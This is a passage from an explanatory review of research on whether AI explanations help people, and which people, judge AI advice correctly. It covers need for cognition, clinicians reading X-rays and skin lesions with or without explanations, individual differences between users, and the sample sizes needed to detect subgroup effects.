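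This is good evidence that the trait doesn't always matter, but it doesn't replicate the 2021 experiment. Cau and Spano deliberately left out cognitive forcing, and their main test compared the two groups' accuracy, not how much each group gained from an explanation. An earlier experiment of theirs is closer to the 2021 design, because people judging job applications could open explanations on demand, which is a mild kind of forcing. Again, the two groups did not differ in accuracy or overreliance.

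*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes experiments in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. According to Cau and Spano, the researchers tested whether need for cognition changed the effect of explanations on overreliance on hard mazes, and found no evidence that it did. The mazes may have been so hard that even people who like thinking gave up and followed the AI.

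Other experiments have found a difference between people high and low in need for cognition. In a study of nutrition decisions that Cau and Spano describe, people high in the trait learned more from explanations shown without a recommendation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. People high in need for cognition again benefited more from explanations. But partial explanations, designed to make people think, reduced overreliance less than full explanations did. This raises doubts about whether cognitive forcing helps on average, as well as about whom it helps.

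Language-model assistants give people much more to read and can argue back. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined who is easiest for an assistant to persuade. Within single experiments, scores on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion were only weakly and inconsistently related to whether people were persuaded. In pooled data from three experiments, need for cognition stood out among the questionnaire's ten subscales. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it were about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded.

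After correction for the number of subscales, that result narrowly missed significance (p = .054), though a related result for changes in confidence remained significant (p = .009). The estimates also combine cases where the assistant was right with cases where it was wrong, so they could reflect stubbornness as well as good judgment.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) comes closer to testing whether an intervention helps some people more. The researchers gave users of a language-model assistant feedback meant to make them reflect on their own thinking. People high in need for cognition delegated fewer answers to the assistant and did better without it, but the trait did not significantly change how well the feedback worked. The analysis was exploratory, and its null result is only weak evidence that everyone benefits equally.

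If need for cognition does matter, designers could vary the help instead of using the same forcing design on everyone. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) trained software on the recorded decisions of 142 people choosing exercises for others. For each decision, the software picked one of four kinds of help, taking into account the user's need for cognition and the AI's uncertainty. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version trained to maximize accuracy improved the decisions of both the group with high need for cognition and the group with low need for cognition.

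In the first experiment, another version, trained to improve people's own skills, taught people who enjoy effortful thinking less more than the version trained for accuracy did. That advantage did not reappear in the second experiment, which had three times as many participants.

The recorded decisions also showed that people low in need for cognition seldom asked for the AI's help when they had to request it. For them, an on-demand design may amount to having no AI, so a hospital or bank considering one should check which users request its help.

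## Medical explanations tested on specialists and on other doctors

Hospital staff also differ in how much training they have in the task. Radiologists specialize in reading medical images. Emergency doctors read chest X-rays too, often at night when no radiologist is on duty, but with much less training. Researchers call this task expertise, and several have tested whether it changes how doctors respond to AI advice and explanations.

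### Right and wrong advice about chest X-rays

For *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short history and advice that proposed a diagnosis. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. None of the doctors saw an explanation.

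The first two rows of this table follow from the shares and differences that Gaube and colleagues published.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 90% | 75% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 50% | 38% |
| Followed both pieces of wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected both pieces of wrong advice | 28% | 17% |

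Radiologists did better than the other doctors whether the advice was right or wrong, but the gap in performance between right and wrong advice was about as large for radiologists (40 percentage points) as for the other doctors (38). Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show how well either group would have done without it.

Radiologists rated advice lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as often. A hospital that only asked its radiologists for their opinion of the AI would have overestimated how cautious they were about following its advice.

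Gaube and colleagues called the doctors who followed both pieces of wrong advice "susceptible", but found that none of the traits they measured predicted who these doctors were. Two pieces of wrong advice are too few to identify a susceptible person. If every radiologist had an even chance of following each one, a quarter would follow both and a quarter would follow neither, which is close to what happened.

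### Arrows that helped doctors agree with correct advice

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment that added explanations. In it, 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency doctors each saw eight X-rays, four of them with arrows pointing to the area on which the proposed diagnosis was based. A senior radiologist had marked these areas, so the experiment tested something close to an ideal explanation rather than the output of an explanation method such as LIME. This time all the advice was correct.

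Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the internal and emergency doctors (p = .042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = .120). These results do not establish that explanations help only non-specialists because, as in the meal experiment, the researchers did not report a test of whether the two groups' gains differed. The published figures imply a difference of 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so the true effect may even have been larger for the radiologists.

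Radiologists also had less room to improve, because they were right about 90% of the time without arrows, compared with about 79% for the other doctors. Arrows removed roughly a third of the radiologists' mistakes and about a quarter of the other doctors'. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows seem to have helped the radiologists considerably too.

The average gain across all participants was about 4.6 points, but that figure depends on the mix of doctors the researchers chose, just over half of whom were not radiologists. A hospital that wants to support its emergency doctors at night should start from their estimate of 5.7 points, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 11. For a radiology department, the estimate is 3.4 points and the true effect could be zero. Someone who read only the radiologists' result might conclude that physicians in general don't need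 arrows and withhold them from emergency doctors. Rules on testing medical devices treat distinct groups of users separately for similar reasons.

A bigger problem with "accuracy" in this experiment is that the advice was always correct, so doctors were right exactly when they agreed with it. The arrows could have produced the same result by helping doctors see the disease or merely by making them more willing to accept any advice.

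Gaube and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to test a system that almost never fails, and because they worried that wrong advice among only eight cases might make the adviser seem incompetent, leading participants to dismiss its advice more often. They also acknowledge that their participants would probably have accepted wrong advice, as the doctors in the earlier experiment often did. The result is therefore decent evidence that arrows help non-specialists accept correct advice, but not that they help anyone catch a mistake.

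### Heatmaps and a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review it. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial that tested whether this works. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, who published the trial in 2023, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, with a median age of 34.

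Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI they were right 73% of the time. They then saw six patients along with an AI model's ratings. The model was reasonably accurate for three of them, and the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or older.

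According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations and 231 did not. The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from the original 73%.

| | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may therefore have helped a little or not at all, and even the top of that range is less than two-thirds of the loss.

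This result counts against the expectation that explanations will expose a bad model. In Ferrario and Loi's example, a dermatologist overrules an AI because the highlighted pixels lie well away from the lesion. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a similar chance to spot a faulty AI, showing them heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. On average, the clinicians made little use of that chance. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A clinician who sees a bright patch over the ribs may wonder what the AI has detected there instead of concluding that it has made a mistake.

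The participants were not radiologists, who might be quicker to see that a patient's bones have nothing to do with pneumonia. The trial also tested only heatmaps, and a sentence saying that the model had relied on the patient's age might have worked much better. The results are therefore too narrow to show that explanations cannot protect doctors from biased AI, but a hospital should not count on heatmaps to protect clinicians like these.

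### Dermatologists who trusted the AI more without becoming more accurate

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) measured trust, confidence and accuracy separately. Their 116 participants, from many countries, were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 dermatologists in training and one specialist nurse. They had to distinguish melanomas, dangerous skin cancers, from harmless moles in magnified photographs.

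Of the 116 participants, 109 judged the same lesions three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked first without help, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The other seven took part only in the second and third rounds. The explanations named the features the AI had found, as a dermatologist might, such as "thick reticular or branched lines", and outlined where they were. To train the AI, 14 dermatologists had marked such features on 3,611 images.

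The doctors' average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the AI's diagnosis. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .34). The explanations also increased the doctors' trust in the AI's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. A company could truthfully advertise both increases, even though the explanations didn't change the AI's diagnoses and barely improved the doctors'.

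The doctors' behaviour suggests that they had not trusted the AI too little before, so more trust was not clearly an improvement. With explanations, they agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses 67.9% of the time, up from 63%, though the increase was not statistically significant. The AI was right about 81% of the time, so agreement with its correct diagnoses must have risen only from roughly 80% to 82%. These results give no sign that explanations helped doctors tell good advice from bad.

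The doctors' trust also did not vary with the AI's confidence. The explanations indicated whether the evidence for a feature was strong, yet average trust was 6.95 out of 10 when the AI was confident and 6.96 when it was not. For melanomas, trust was somewhat higher when the AI named the same features the doctor had picked out weeks earlier. Doctors may have trusted explanations that sounded like their own reasoning, which is understandable but gives limited protection if the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

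Participants always saw the explanations last, when they had more practice with the lesions and the AI, so some of the extra trust and confidence may come from familiarity. A fairer test would have shown half the participants the AI's diagnosis a second time, still without explanations.

Evidence of well-calibrated trust is fairly scarce in healthcare as a whole. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 57 studies and found 11 that reported clinicians' trust matching the AI's competence.

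### Experience did not always work the same way

The dermatologists who used magnified images most gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used them did best with the AI's diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. People usually draw the opposite conclusion from the X-ray experiment, where the less expert doctors seemed to gain more.

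The form of the explanation may account for this. An arrow shows a doctor where to look and requires no special vocabulary, so it may help people most when they would otherwise look in the wrong place. A phrase like "thick reticular or branched lines" is useful only to someone who knows what such lines look like and what they mean. Chanda and colleagues warn that clinicians who know the descriptive system benefit disproportionately. If this is right, predicting whether specialists or non-specialists will gain more requires knowing what kind of explanation they will see.

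Both patterns are weak, and the one among dermatologists did not reappear in a later study. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists with a similar but more accurate AI. This time explanations significantly raised their average accuracy, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = .013), and the gain was unrelated to years of experience (correlation −0.08).

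In the later study, the researchers switched to showing only the explanation the AI was most confident about, and they stopped asking participants to rate their trust and confidence after each lesion. They also measured experience in years rather than by how often people used magnified images, so the two studies did not test quite the same moderator. Participants again saw the AI's diagnoses without explanations first, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

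Other recent work often finds that less experienced doctors gain more from AI, but this finding is about the AI's answers, not its explanations. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) reports that trainees, emergency doctors and other non-specialists generally improved more than specialists. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) found the same tendency in several of 13 studies, though many of the experience groups in those studies contained a single doctor. It makes sense that people who know less have more to gain from a good answer, but they may not have more to gain from the reasons for it.

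In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors predicted how patients would respond to treatment, first alone and then with a model's prediction and SHAP scores. With the model's output, the specialists identified 83% of the patients whose disease would be brought under control, up from 68%, and the other doctors identified 90%, up from 77%. The doctors saw the prediction and the scores together, so the improvement could have come entirely from the prediction.

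Studies that add the explanation as a separate step usually find that it contributes much less than the AI's answer. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes one such study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The table compares their accuracy with that of the dermatologists and of the US hospital clinicians with the standard model.

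| Participants | No AI | AI's answer | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 US hospital clinicians | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| 116 dermatology clinicians (2024) | 66.2% (109 of them) | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 76 dermatologists (2025) | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Explanations added about 1 to 3 points on average in each of the four groups. An effect of this size would be useful if real, but studies of a hundred doctors can barely detect it, let alone show that it is larger for some kinds of doctor than for others.

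### How much individual doctors differ

These averages are small partly because some participants improved while others got worse. Among the 116 dermatology clinicians, 52 became more accurate with explanations, 34 became less accurate and 30 stayed the same. In the 2025 study, the figures were 34, 20 and 22. Each person judged only about 15 lesions, so much of this variation must be due to chance.

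*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) had enough data to separate luck from lasting differences. The researchers analysed the judgments of 140 radiologists, most of whom read 60 cases each, with and without AI predictions. The AI gave no explanations. The radiologists rated the probability of each of 15 conditions from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each probability was from a reference answer.

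After allowing for chance, the half of the radiologists who did best with AI came about 0.5 points closer to the right answer on average, and the other half moved about 0.4 points further away. These figures are small partly because they average over many rare conditions. Yu and colleagues then used years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools to try to predict who would benefit from AI. The radiologists they expected to gain more and those they expected to gain less had almost identical results (0.07 and 0.09).

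The AI's errors predicted whether it helped radiologists much better than the radiologists' backgrounds did. Radiologists generally performed better with the AI when its prediction was accurate and worse when it was not. A hospital deciding which doctors should get an AI tool may therefore learn more from studying where the AI fails than from comparing the doctors' backgrounds.

Yu and colleagues also found a statistical error that can make weaker doctors appear to gain the most from AI. Suppose a radiologist normally gets 15 of 20 X-rays right. In a test without AI she is unlucky and gets 12, and with AI she gets her usual 15. She seems to have gained three correct answers, even though the AI had no effect. A colleague with the same usual score who is lucky without AI might get 18, then 15 with AI, and seem to have been harmed.

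Yu and colleagues avoided regression to the mean by using one set of cases to measure each radiologist's skill and another to measure the gain. When they used the same cases for both, they found a strong link between poor performance and larger gains, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases.

Regression to the mean affects studies that sort doctors by their scores, not those that sort them by job title or years in practice. It is a reason for caution about an older study of 50 people reading mammograms, which *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* summarizes. With computer assistance, the 44 weaker readers found slightly more of the easier cancers, while the six best readers missed more of the difficult ones. The harm to the best readers may be real, but there were only six of them, and because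 they were selected for high scores, their scores were more likely to fall later anyway.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) examined how individual clinicians responded to explanations. Nine sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, and one obstetric doctor estimated the age of fetuses from 65 images. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with an AI's estimate and 14.3 days when the AI also showed similar images from its training. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and some participants got worse. One participant's agreement with the AI rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

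Participants became slightly more confident with explanations but, unlike the dermatologists, did not trust the AI more. Some found the explanations confusing or noticed that the AI did not judge age as they would.

Nicolson and colleagues found that nothing they knew about the participants beforehand, including age and clinical experience, predicted who would improve. This is weak evidence, because with ten participants only a very strong relationship (a correlation above about 0.63) would have been statistically significant. The participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped were mostly those who had improved. But Nicolson and colleagues note that in earlier studies, clinicians' opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to how much it influenced them, so a hospital should measure clinicians' performance as well as ask for their opinions.

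### Applying a study to a particular hospital

The effect of an explanation in daily use also depends on how often the AI is wrong, and none of these experiments used a typical error rate. Gaube and colleagues showed participants wrong advice for a quarter of patients in 2021 and for none in 2023. In the Michigan trial, the model was biased for half of the patients that clinicians assessed with AI.

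Suppose emergency doctors read 1,000 X-rays with an AI that is wrong about 50 of them. If arrows work as they did in the 2023 experiment, they add about 54 correct diagnoses among the other 950. If the arrows also make doctors 10 percentage points more likely to accept wrong advice, which is a guess, they add 5 mistakes. The net gain is still about 49 correct diagnoses. But the extra mistakes all occur in cases where the doctor was supposed to catch the AI's error, and a study that includes only correct advice can't reveal them.

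In the Michigan study, the average effect of the AI depends heavily on how often the model is biased. Across the six patients each clinician saw with AI, the AI with heatmaps lowered accuracy by an average of about 2.4 points. If the model were biased for only one patient in ten, the same figures imply a gain of about 3 points. The gains and losses would cancel out if it were biased for about one patient in three. A hospital might reasonably accept a model that helps on average, but if the one patient in ten is always someone over 80, older patients bear all the harm while everyone else benefits.

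Half of the lesions in each dermatology study were melanomas, and Chanda and colleagues note that their findings may not apply in clinics, where most lesions are clearly benign. An explanation that makes doctors more willing to diagnose melanoma would look better in such a study than in a clinic, where it would lead to many unnecessary operations.

Few studies are strong enough to support calculations like these. In the review that describes the neurosurgeons, only eight of the studies assessed (15.7%) were judged to have a low risk of bias. In the study rated most rigorous, which had 118 participants, counterfactual explanations did better than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts.

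A hospital could run a test in which its own emergency doctors and radiologists read old cases whose diagnoses are known. Some would see only the AI's answer, and others would also see the explanation. If the AI is wrong one time in 20, a test with a realistic share of mistakes would include only five mistakes in every 100 cases, too few to learn much about overreliance. The hospital could include more mistakes than normal and then reweight the results, as in the loan example. It could not include too many, though, because doctors who notice that the AI is often wrong will be more careful than on a normal shift.

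## A study that found few differences between users

Yu and colleagues knew a good deal about their radiologists but could not predict which of them would benefit from AI. If users' traits usually matter this little, unrepresentative samples do less harm, because a sample distorts an average effect only when it differs from the population in traits that change the effect. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) suggest in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* that lay users may be more alike than different, and that tailoring explanations to individuals may be a "rabbit hole".

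### Checking a model's judgments of online comments

Nimmo and colleagues recruited 149 people on Prolific and asked them to imagine working for a social media company whose new AI labelled comments as toxic or non-toxic. Participants had 20 minutes to check as many as possible of 100 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They saw each comment with the model's label, its confidence and LIME's weights for the ten most important words. In a comment complaining about political correctness, for example, "Bastard" had a weight of 0.829 and no other word had more than 0.03. Participants could correct the label, change a word's weight or add a word that LIME had missed.

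The researchers recorded each person's age, gender and experience with AI, along with five personality traits. They compared these with four outcomes: engagement with the task, trust, perceived understanding on a scale from 1 to 5, and actual understanding. They measured actual understanding with 12 questions about how the system worked, worth 15 points in total.

The table shows how scores on that test varied with each trait. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.

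| Comparison | Difference in score (out of 15) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years older | −0.55 | −0.92 to −0.18 |
| One point higher in openness (1 to 7) | −0.47 | −0.88 to −0.06 |
| One point higher in conscientiousness | −0.27 | −0.62 to +0.09 |
| One point higher in agreeableness | −0.23 | −0.59 to +0.14 |
| One point higher in neuroticism | +0.08 | −0.23 to +0.39 |
| One point higher in extraversion | −0.03 | −0.34 to +0.28 |
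| Men compared with women | +0.12 | −0.75 to +0.98 |
| One point more AI experience (0 to 10) | −0.13 | −0.58 to +0.32 |

Only age and openness had a statistically significant relationship with actual understanding, and both relationships were negative. The standardized coefficients were −0.23 for age (−0.28 in a model without personality) and −0.19 for openness. People higher in openness also trusted the system less, but the model behind that result was not significant as a whole. Nimmo and colleagues found the openness results counterintuitive and suspect they arose because the short personality questionnaire they used is known to measure openness poorly.

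The age difference is larger than the phrase "very few user characteristics mattered" suggests. A 60-year-old would score about 2.2 points lower than a 20-year-old with the same personality, on a test where the average was about 11. That difference is roughly 0.8 standard deviations, large enough to matter to a company with many older customers.

The evidence on gender is more reassuring because the interval excludes a gap of more than about one point in either direction. Men and women probably understood this system about equally well.

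Participants' ratings of their own understanding had almost no relationship with their test scores (a correlation of 0.01). A company that tailored explanations to make people feel informed might therefore not improve their understanding at all.

### The case against tailoring explanations to individuals

Nimmo and colleagues think that researchers study traits like age partly because recruitment sites supply the data anyway. Traits are also an easy way to explain why one system does better than another, and a paper about one trait tends to lead to more papers about traits.

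They also raise practical problems with tailoring explanations to personality. A company would need its users to fill in a questionnaire, which is worth the trouble only if they use the system often. Few explainable systems for lay users are used that often. An applicant who gets one refusal letter from a bank will not want to answer ten questions about her personality first. Even if she did, the bank would not know how to use the answers. Older participants understood less, but nobody has established which design would help them understand more.

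In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants preferred explanations in ordinary language to the other formats and made fewer mistakes with them. If one format is best for most people, choosing it could easily matter more than tailoring explanations to each user.

This is a good argument against fine-grained personalization, but Nimmo and colleagues still want researchers to look first at larger groups with different needs, such as data scientists, subject experts and regulators. Their position is therefore compatible with the differences that Ehsan and colleagues found between AI students and crowd workers.

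The study's sample could not have revealed such differences. Participants rated their AI experience between 1 and 6 out of 10, and about 95% rated it between 1 and 4. If scores changed linearly with experience, someone six points more experienced than the average participant could score anywhere from 3.5 points lower to 1.9 points higher. All participants also came from one recruitment site, spoke fluent English and lived in mostly English-speaking countries, so the study cannot show whether explanations work differently in India or for people who avoid online studies.

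The sample was also small for finding differences between users. Nimmo and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 117 people, but their figures match a calculation for detecting whether all eight traits together explain at least 13% of the variation in an outcome. The study would miss a correlation of 0.1 between a single trait and an outcome about three times in four. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed very small effects.

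### Predicting a score and changing an effect

All 149 participants saw LIME's explanations. The researchers could find out whether older people understood the system less, but without a comparison group that saw no explanations, they could not find out whether the explanations helped older people less.

Medical researchers have names for this distinction. *Research methods for subgrouping low back pain* separates prognostic factors, which predict how patients will fare regardless of treatment, from treatment effect modifiers, which predict how much a particular treatment will help. If every patient gets the same treatment, researchers cannot tell the two apart.

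The hypothetical scores below show why this matters for explanations.

| What explanations do | Younger people, without → with | Older people, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Help both groups equally | 9 → 11 | 7 → 9 |
| Help only younger people | 9 → 11 | 9 → 9 |
| Help only older people | 11 → 11 | 9 → 11 |

A study in which everyone sees explanations gives only the second number in each pair. The first two rows would look identical, with older people two points behind. In the third row, age would seem not to matter, even though only older people benefited. The lack of a relationship with gender or extraversion could hide a similar pattern, although it would be a coincidence if the explanations closed a gap exactly.

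Adding a group without explanations would also require a different test, because people who had never seen LIME's weights could not answer questions about them. They could still predict how the model would label new comments.

In the experiment reported in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to see no explanation, feature scores, a counterfactual with a single value, or a counterfactual with a range of values. Only counterfactuals with a range significantly improved both understanding and trust compared with no explanation. The researchers also asked participants about their knowledge of AI, but left the role of individual differences to future research.

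### How many people it takes to find a difference

Researchers can look for subgroup effects if a study has a comparison group, but they need many more participants to find them than to find an average effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman explained the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) and in a 2023 follow-up with nearly the same title.

Suppose N people take part and a random half of them see explanations. Their scores have a standard deviation of σ. Each average comes from N/2 people, so the standard error of the average effect is

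√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

Now suppose that half of the people in each arm have technical training. To find out whether explanations help trained people more, the researchers estimate the effect in each group and subtract one from the other. That calculation uses four averages, each from only N/4 people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The difference between the groups' effects therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes four times as many people. Researchers need four times the sample to have the same chance of detecting a difference as large as the average effect, and sixteen times the sample if the difference is half as large.

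The multiplier is larger when the groups are unequal. If a share p of the participants has technical training, the multiplier for an equally large difference is 1/(p × (1 − p)), which is 4 for equal groups and about 11 for a 10/90 split.

In the loan example, a study needs about 1,220 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point average effect. The table shows how many people it needs for the same chance of detecting differences between trained and untrained people.

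| Difference between the two groups' effects | 50/50 split | 10/90 split |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 1,220 | 3,390 |
| 8 points | 4,880 | 13,560 |
| 4 points | 19,520 | 54,220 |

An ordinary study could detect the 16-point difference assumed in the loan example. Researchers can also avoid needing the sample sizes in the last column by recruiting equal numbers of trained and untrained people, then reweighting the results to match the bank's customers. Having each person judge many applications would further reduce the number of people needed.

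Similar figures appear in medicine. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* gives the example of a breast cancer trial that needs 120 patients per arm to detect an overall effect, but 449 per arm to detect that the treatment works only on high-grade tumours. The trial in *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain* was too small by this standard. Its researchers knew this, so they focused on the estimated size of the differences and treated the results as ideas to test later.

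Several of Gelman's readers asked why anyone should expect the difference to be half the average effect. He replied that this is a sensible starting point for a treatment that works fairly consistently, such as one with an effect of 15 in one group and 25 in the other. If the effect is zero in one group and 40 in the other, researchers need no extra people to detect the difference. Nobody knows which case is more typical of explanations.

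On Gelman's assumption, a study with an 80% chance of detecting its average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the difference between groups. If it does detect that difference, its estimate will be more than three times too large on average. Many such studies together would produce mostly null results and a few large differences, even if the true difference were the same in all of them.

*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that null results from small trials can give a false sense of consistency. If Nimmo and colleagues had shown explanations to only half of their 149 participants, a difference between two equal age groups would have had to be about 2.5 points out of 15 for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* says that a null result from a large enough study is evidence that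 a trait has little effect. Cau and Spano's null result on need for cognition is closer to this standard because its margin of error was fairly small.

### Preferences that varied with the person and the decision

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Nimmo and colleagues. They analysed responses from 698 US residents on Prolific, and devoted one of three recruitment rounds to people aged 55 and over. Each participant read about one AI decision, such as a loan refusal, a medical diagnosis, a film recommendation or a driving app's prediction of a late arrival. They then ranked six explanations of it.

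One of these, the "complete" explanation, listed all the causes of the decision, and another was a counterfactual. Two others contrasted the person with someone who got the opposite result, or with their own past. The last two described other people who got the same result.

Participants rated the complete explanation highest overall for understandability, trust and usefulness, but its lead varied with the kind of decision. After a loan refusal, they preferred counterfactuals and contrasts with successful applicants. For a late arrival, a contrast with the usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation. A bank could act on this without knowing anything about the applicant, since it already knows what kind of decision it is explaining.

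Personal traits also had some influence. People with more education found complete explanations more understandable, and men more often described themselves as rational decision-makers. But most of the standardized coefficients were about 0.1 to 0.2, and some of the influence was indirect. For example, the coefficient linking gender to a rational style was 0.19, and the one linking that style to motivation was 0.07. Multiplying them gives an indirect effect of gender on motivation of about 0.01.

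A coefficient of 0.1 would not justify much tailoring. If half of all users have some trait, and half of all users prefer explanation A to explanation B, a coefficient of 0.1 means that about 55% of people with the trait prefer A, compared with 45% of the rest. Giving everyone A would suit half of users, and tailoring by the trait would raise this to 55%.

Participants' comments revealed stronger preferences than their demographic traits did. Thirteen disliked any comparison, another 14 disliked comparisons with other people, and 17 liked being compared with people similar to themselves. An applicant could state such a preference by clicking a button, so the bank would not have to guess it from her age.

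Ahn and colleagues measured only people's preferences and feelings about the explanations. They did not test understanding or include a group without explanations. Nimmo and colleagues' results could therefore be correct even if preferences differ widely, especially since feeling informed was only weakly related to understanding in their data.

### Who gained trust from text beside the charts

Truss and colleagues had participants rate the same charts with and without AI-written text, a kind of comparison that the other two studies lacked. The researchers could therefore test whether participants' traits changed the effect of the text, but not whether those traits changed the effect of the charts.

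The text raised trust by 0.42 points among people with a master's degree or higher and by 0.16 points among the rest. People who used AI more often also gained more trust, but people who more often used tools for explaining AI gained less trust and less perceived understanding. Experience with AI seemed to increase or reduce the benefit depending on how the researchers asked about it.

These results are less certain than their p-values indicate. Truss and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, but their main model assumed that the text had the same effect on everyone. When they dropped that assumption, the standard errors of the average gains grew by about 60%. The tests of traits probably need a similar adjustment, because they use the same kind of model. With that adjustment, neither education nor AI use would still be significant after correction for the number of tests, but the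 result for explanation tools probably would be.

That result has an ordinary explanation too. People who often used such tools rated the charts higher to begin with, so their ratings had less room to rise on a five-point scale. The sample was also unusual, since 59% of participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly, though some of them may have been thinking of chatbots. About 95% used AI at least weekly, so the result for AI use mostly compares frequent users with very frequent ones.

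Truss and colleagues regard the education result as exploratory and call for more data. A bank should not use it to decide which applicants get text explanations.

### How the findings could fit together

Some of these positive findings are probably due to chance. Nimmo and colleagues tested eight traits against four outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. If no trait mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be an 81% chance of at least one significant result. The openness result (p = .026) would not remain significant after correction for 32 tests, and the age result would remain significant in only one of the two models. If Ahn and colleagues had tested a dozen predictors against five ratings of six explanations, they would have run 360 tests and could expect about 18 significant results by chance.

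Clinical trials have the same problem. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting trials, advises against running many subgroup analyses and recommends reporting which ones were planned. It also recommends testing whether effects differ between subgroups and reporting the size of the difference with an interval. In a survey it cites, 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, but only 42% of those used such a test.

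People responded differently to the text in Truss and colleagues' experiment, and chance is unlikely to explain all of the variation. About a quarter of the participants rated their understanding lower with the text than without it. After allowing for noise in the ratings, the researchers estimated that the effect on understanding had a standard deviation of 0.49 points between people, larger than the average gain of 0.35. Part of this variation may come from the order in which people saw the two versions.

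The most plausible reading is that users differ considerably, but that easily recorded traits predict these differences poorly. Large differences in background, such as between AI students and people who have never programmed, may still matter a good deal. This reading would support Nimmo and colleagues' advice against tailoring by personality, but it would not justify generalizing from a sample of engineers to the public.

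A better test would start with one trait that there is already reason to think matters, such as technical training. Researchers would recruit equal numbers of people with and without it, show explanations to a random half of each group, and count how many of the model's mistakes people caught. Nimmo and colleagues have published their software and data, so another team could adapt their comment-checking task instead of building one from scratch.

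## Tests with fraud analysts, and how the task changes the result

Nimmo and colleagues' participants checked comments for a company that did not employ them. Recruiting people who do the job may not be enough to solve this problem. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on professional fraud analysts, using real payments and a system the analysts knew well. A later experiment with the same analysts reached a different conclusion about the same explanation methods.

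### Three analysts and 1,300 payments

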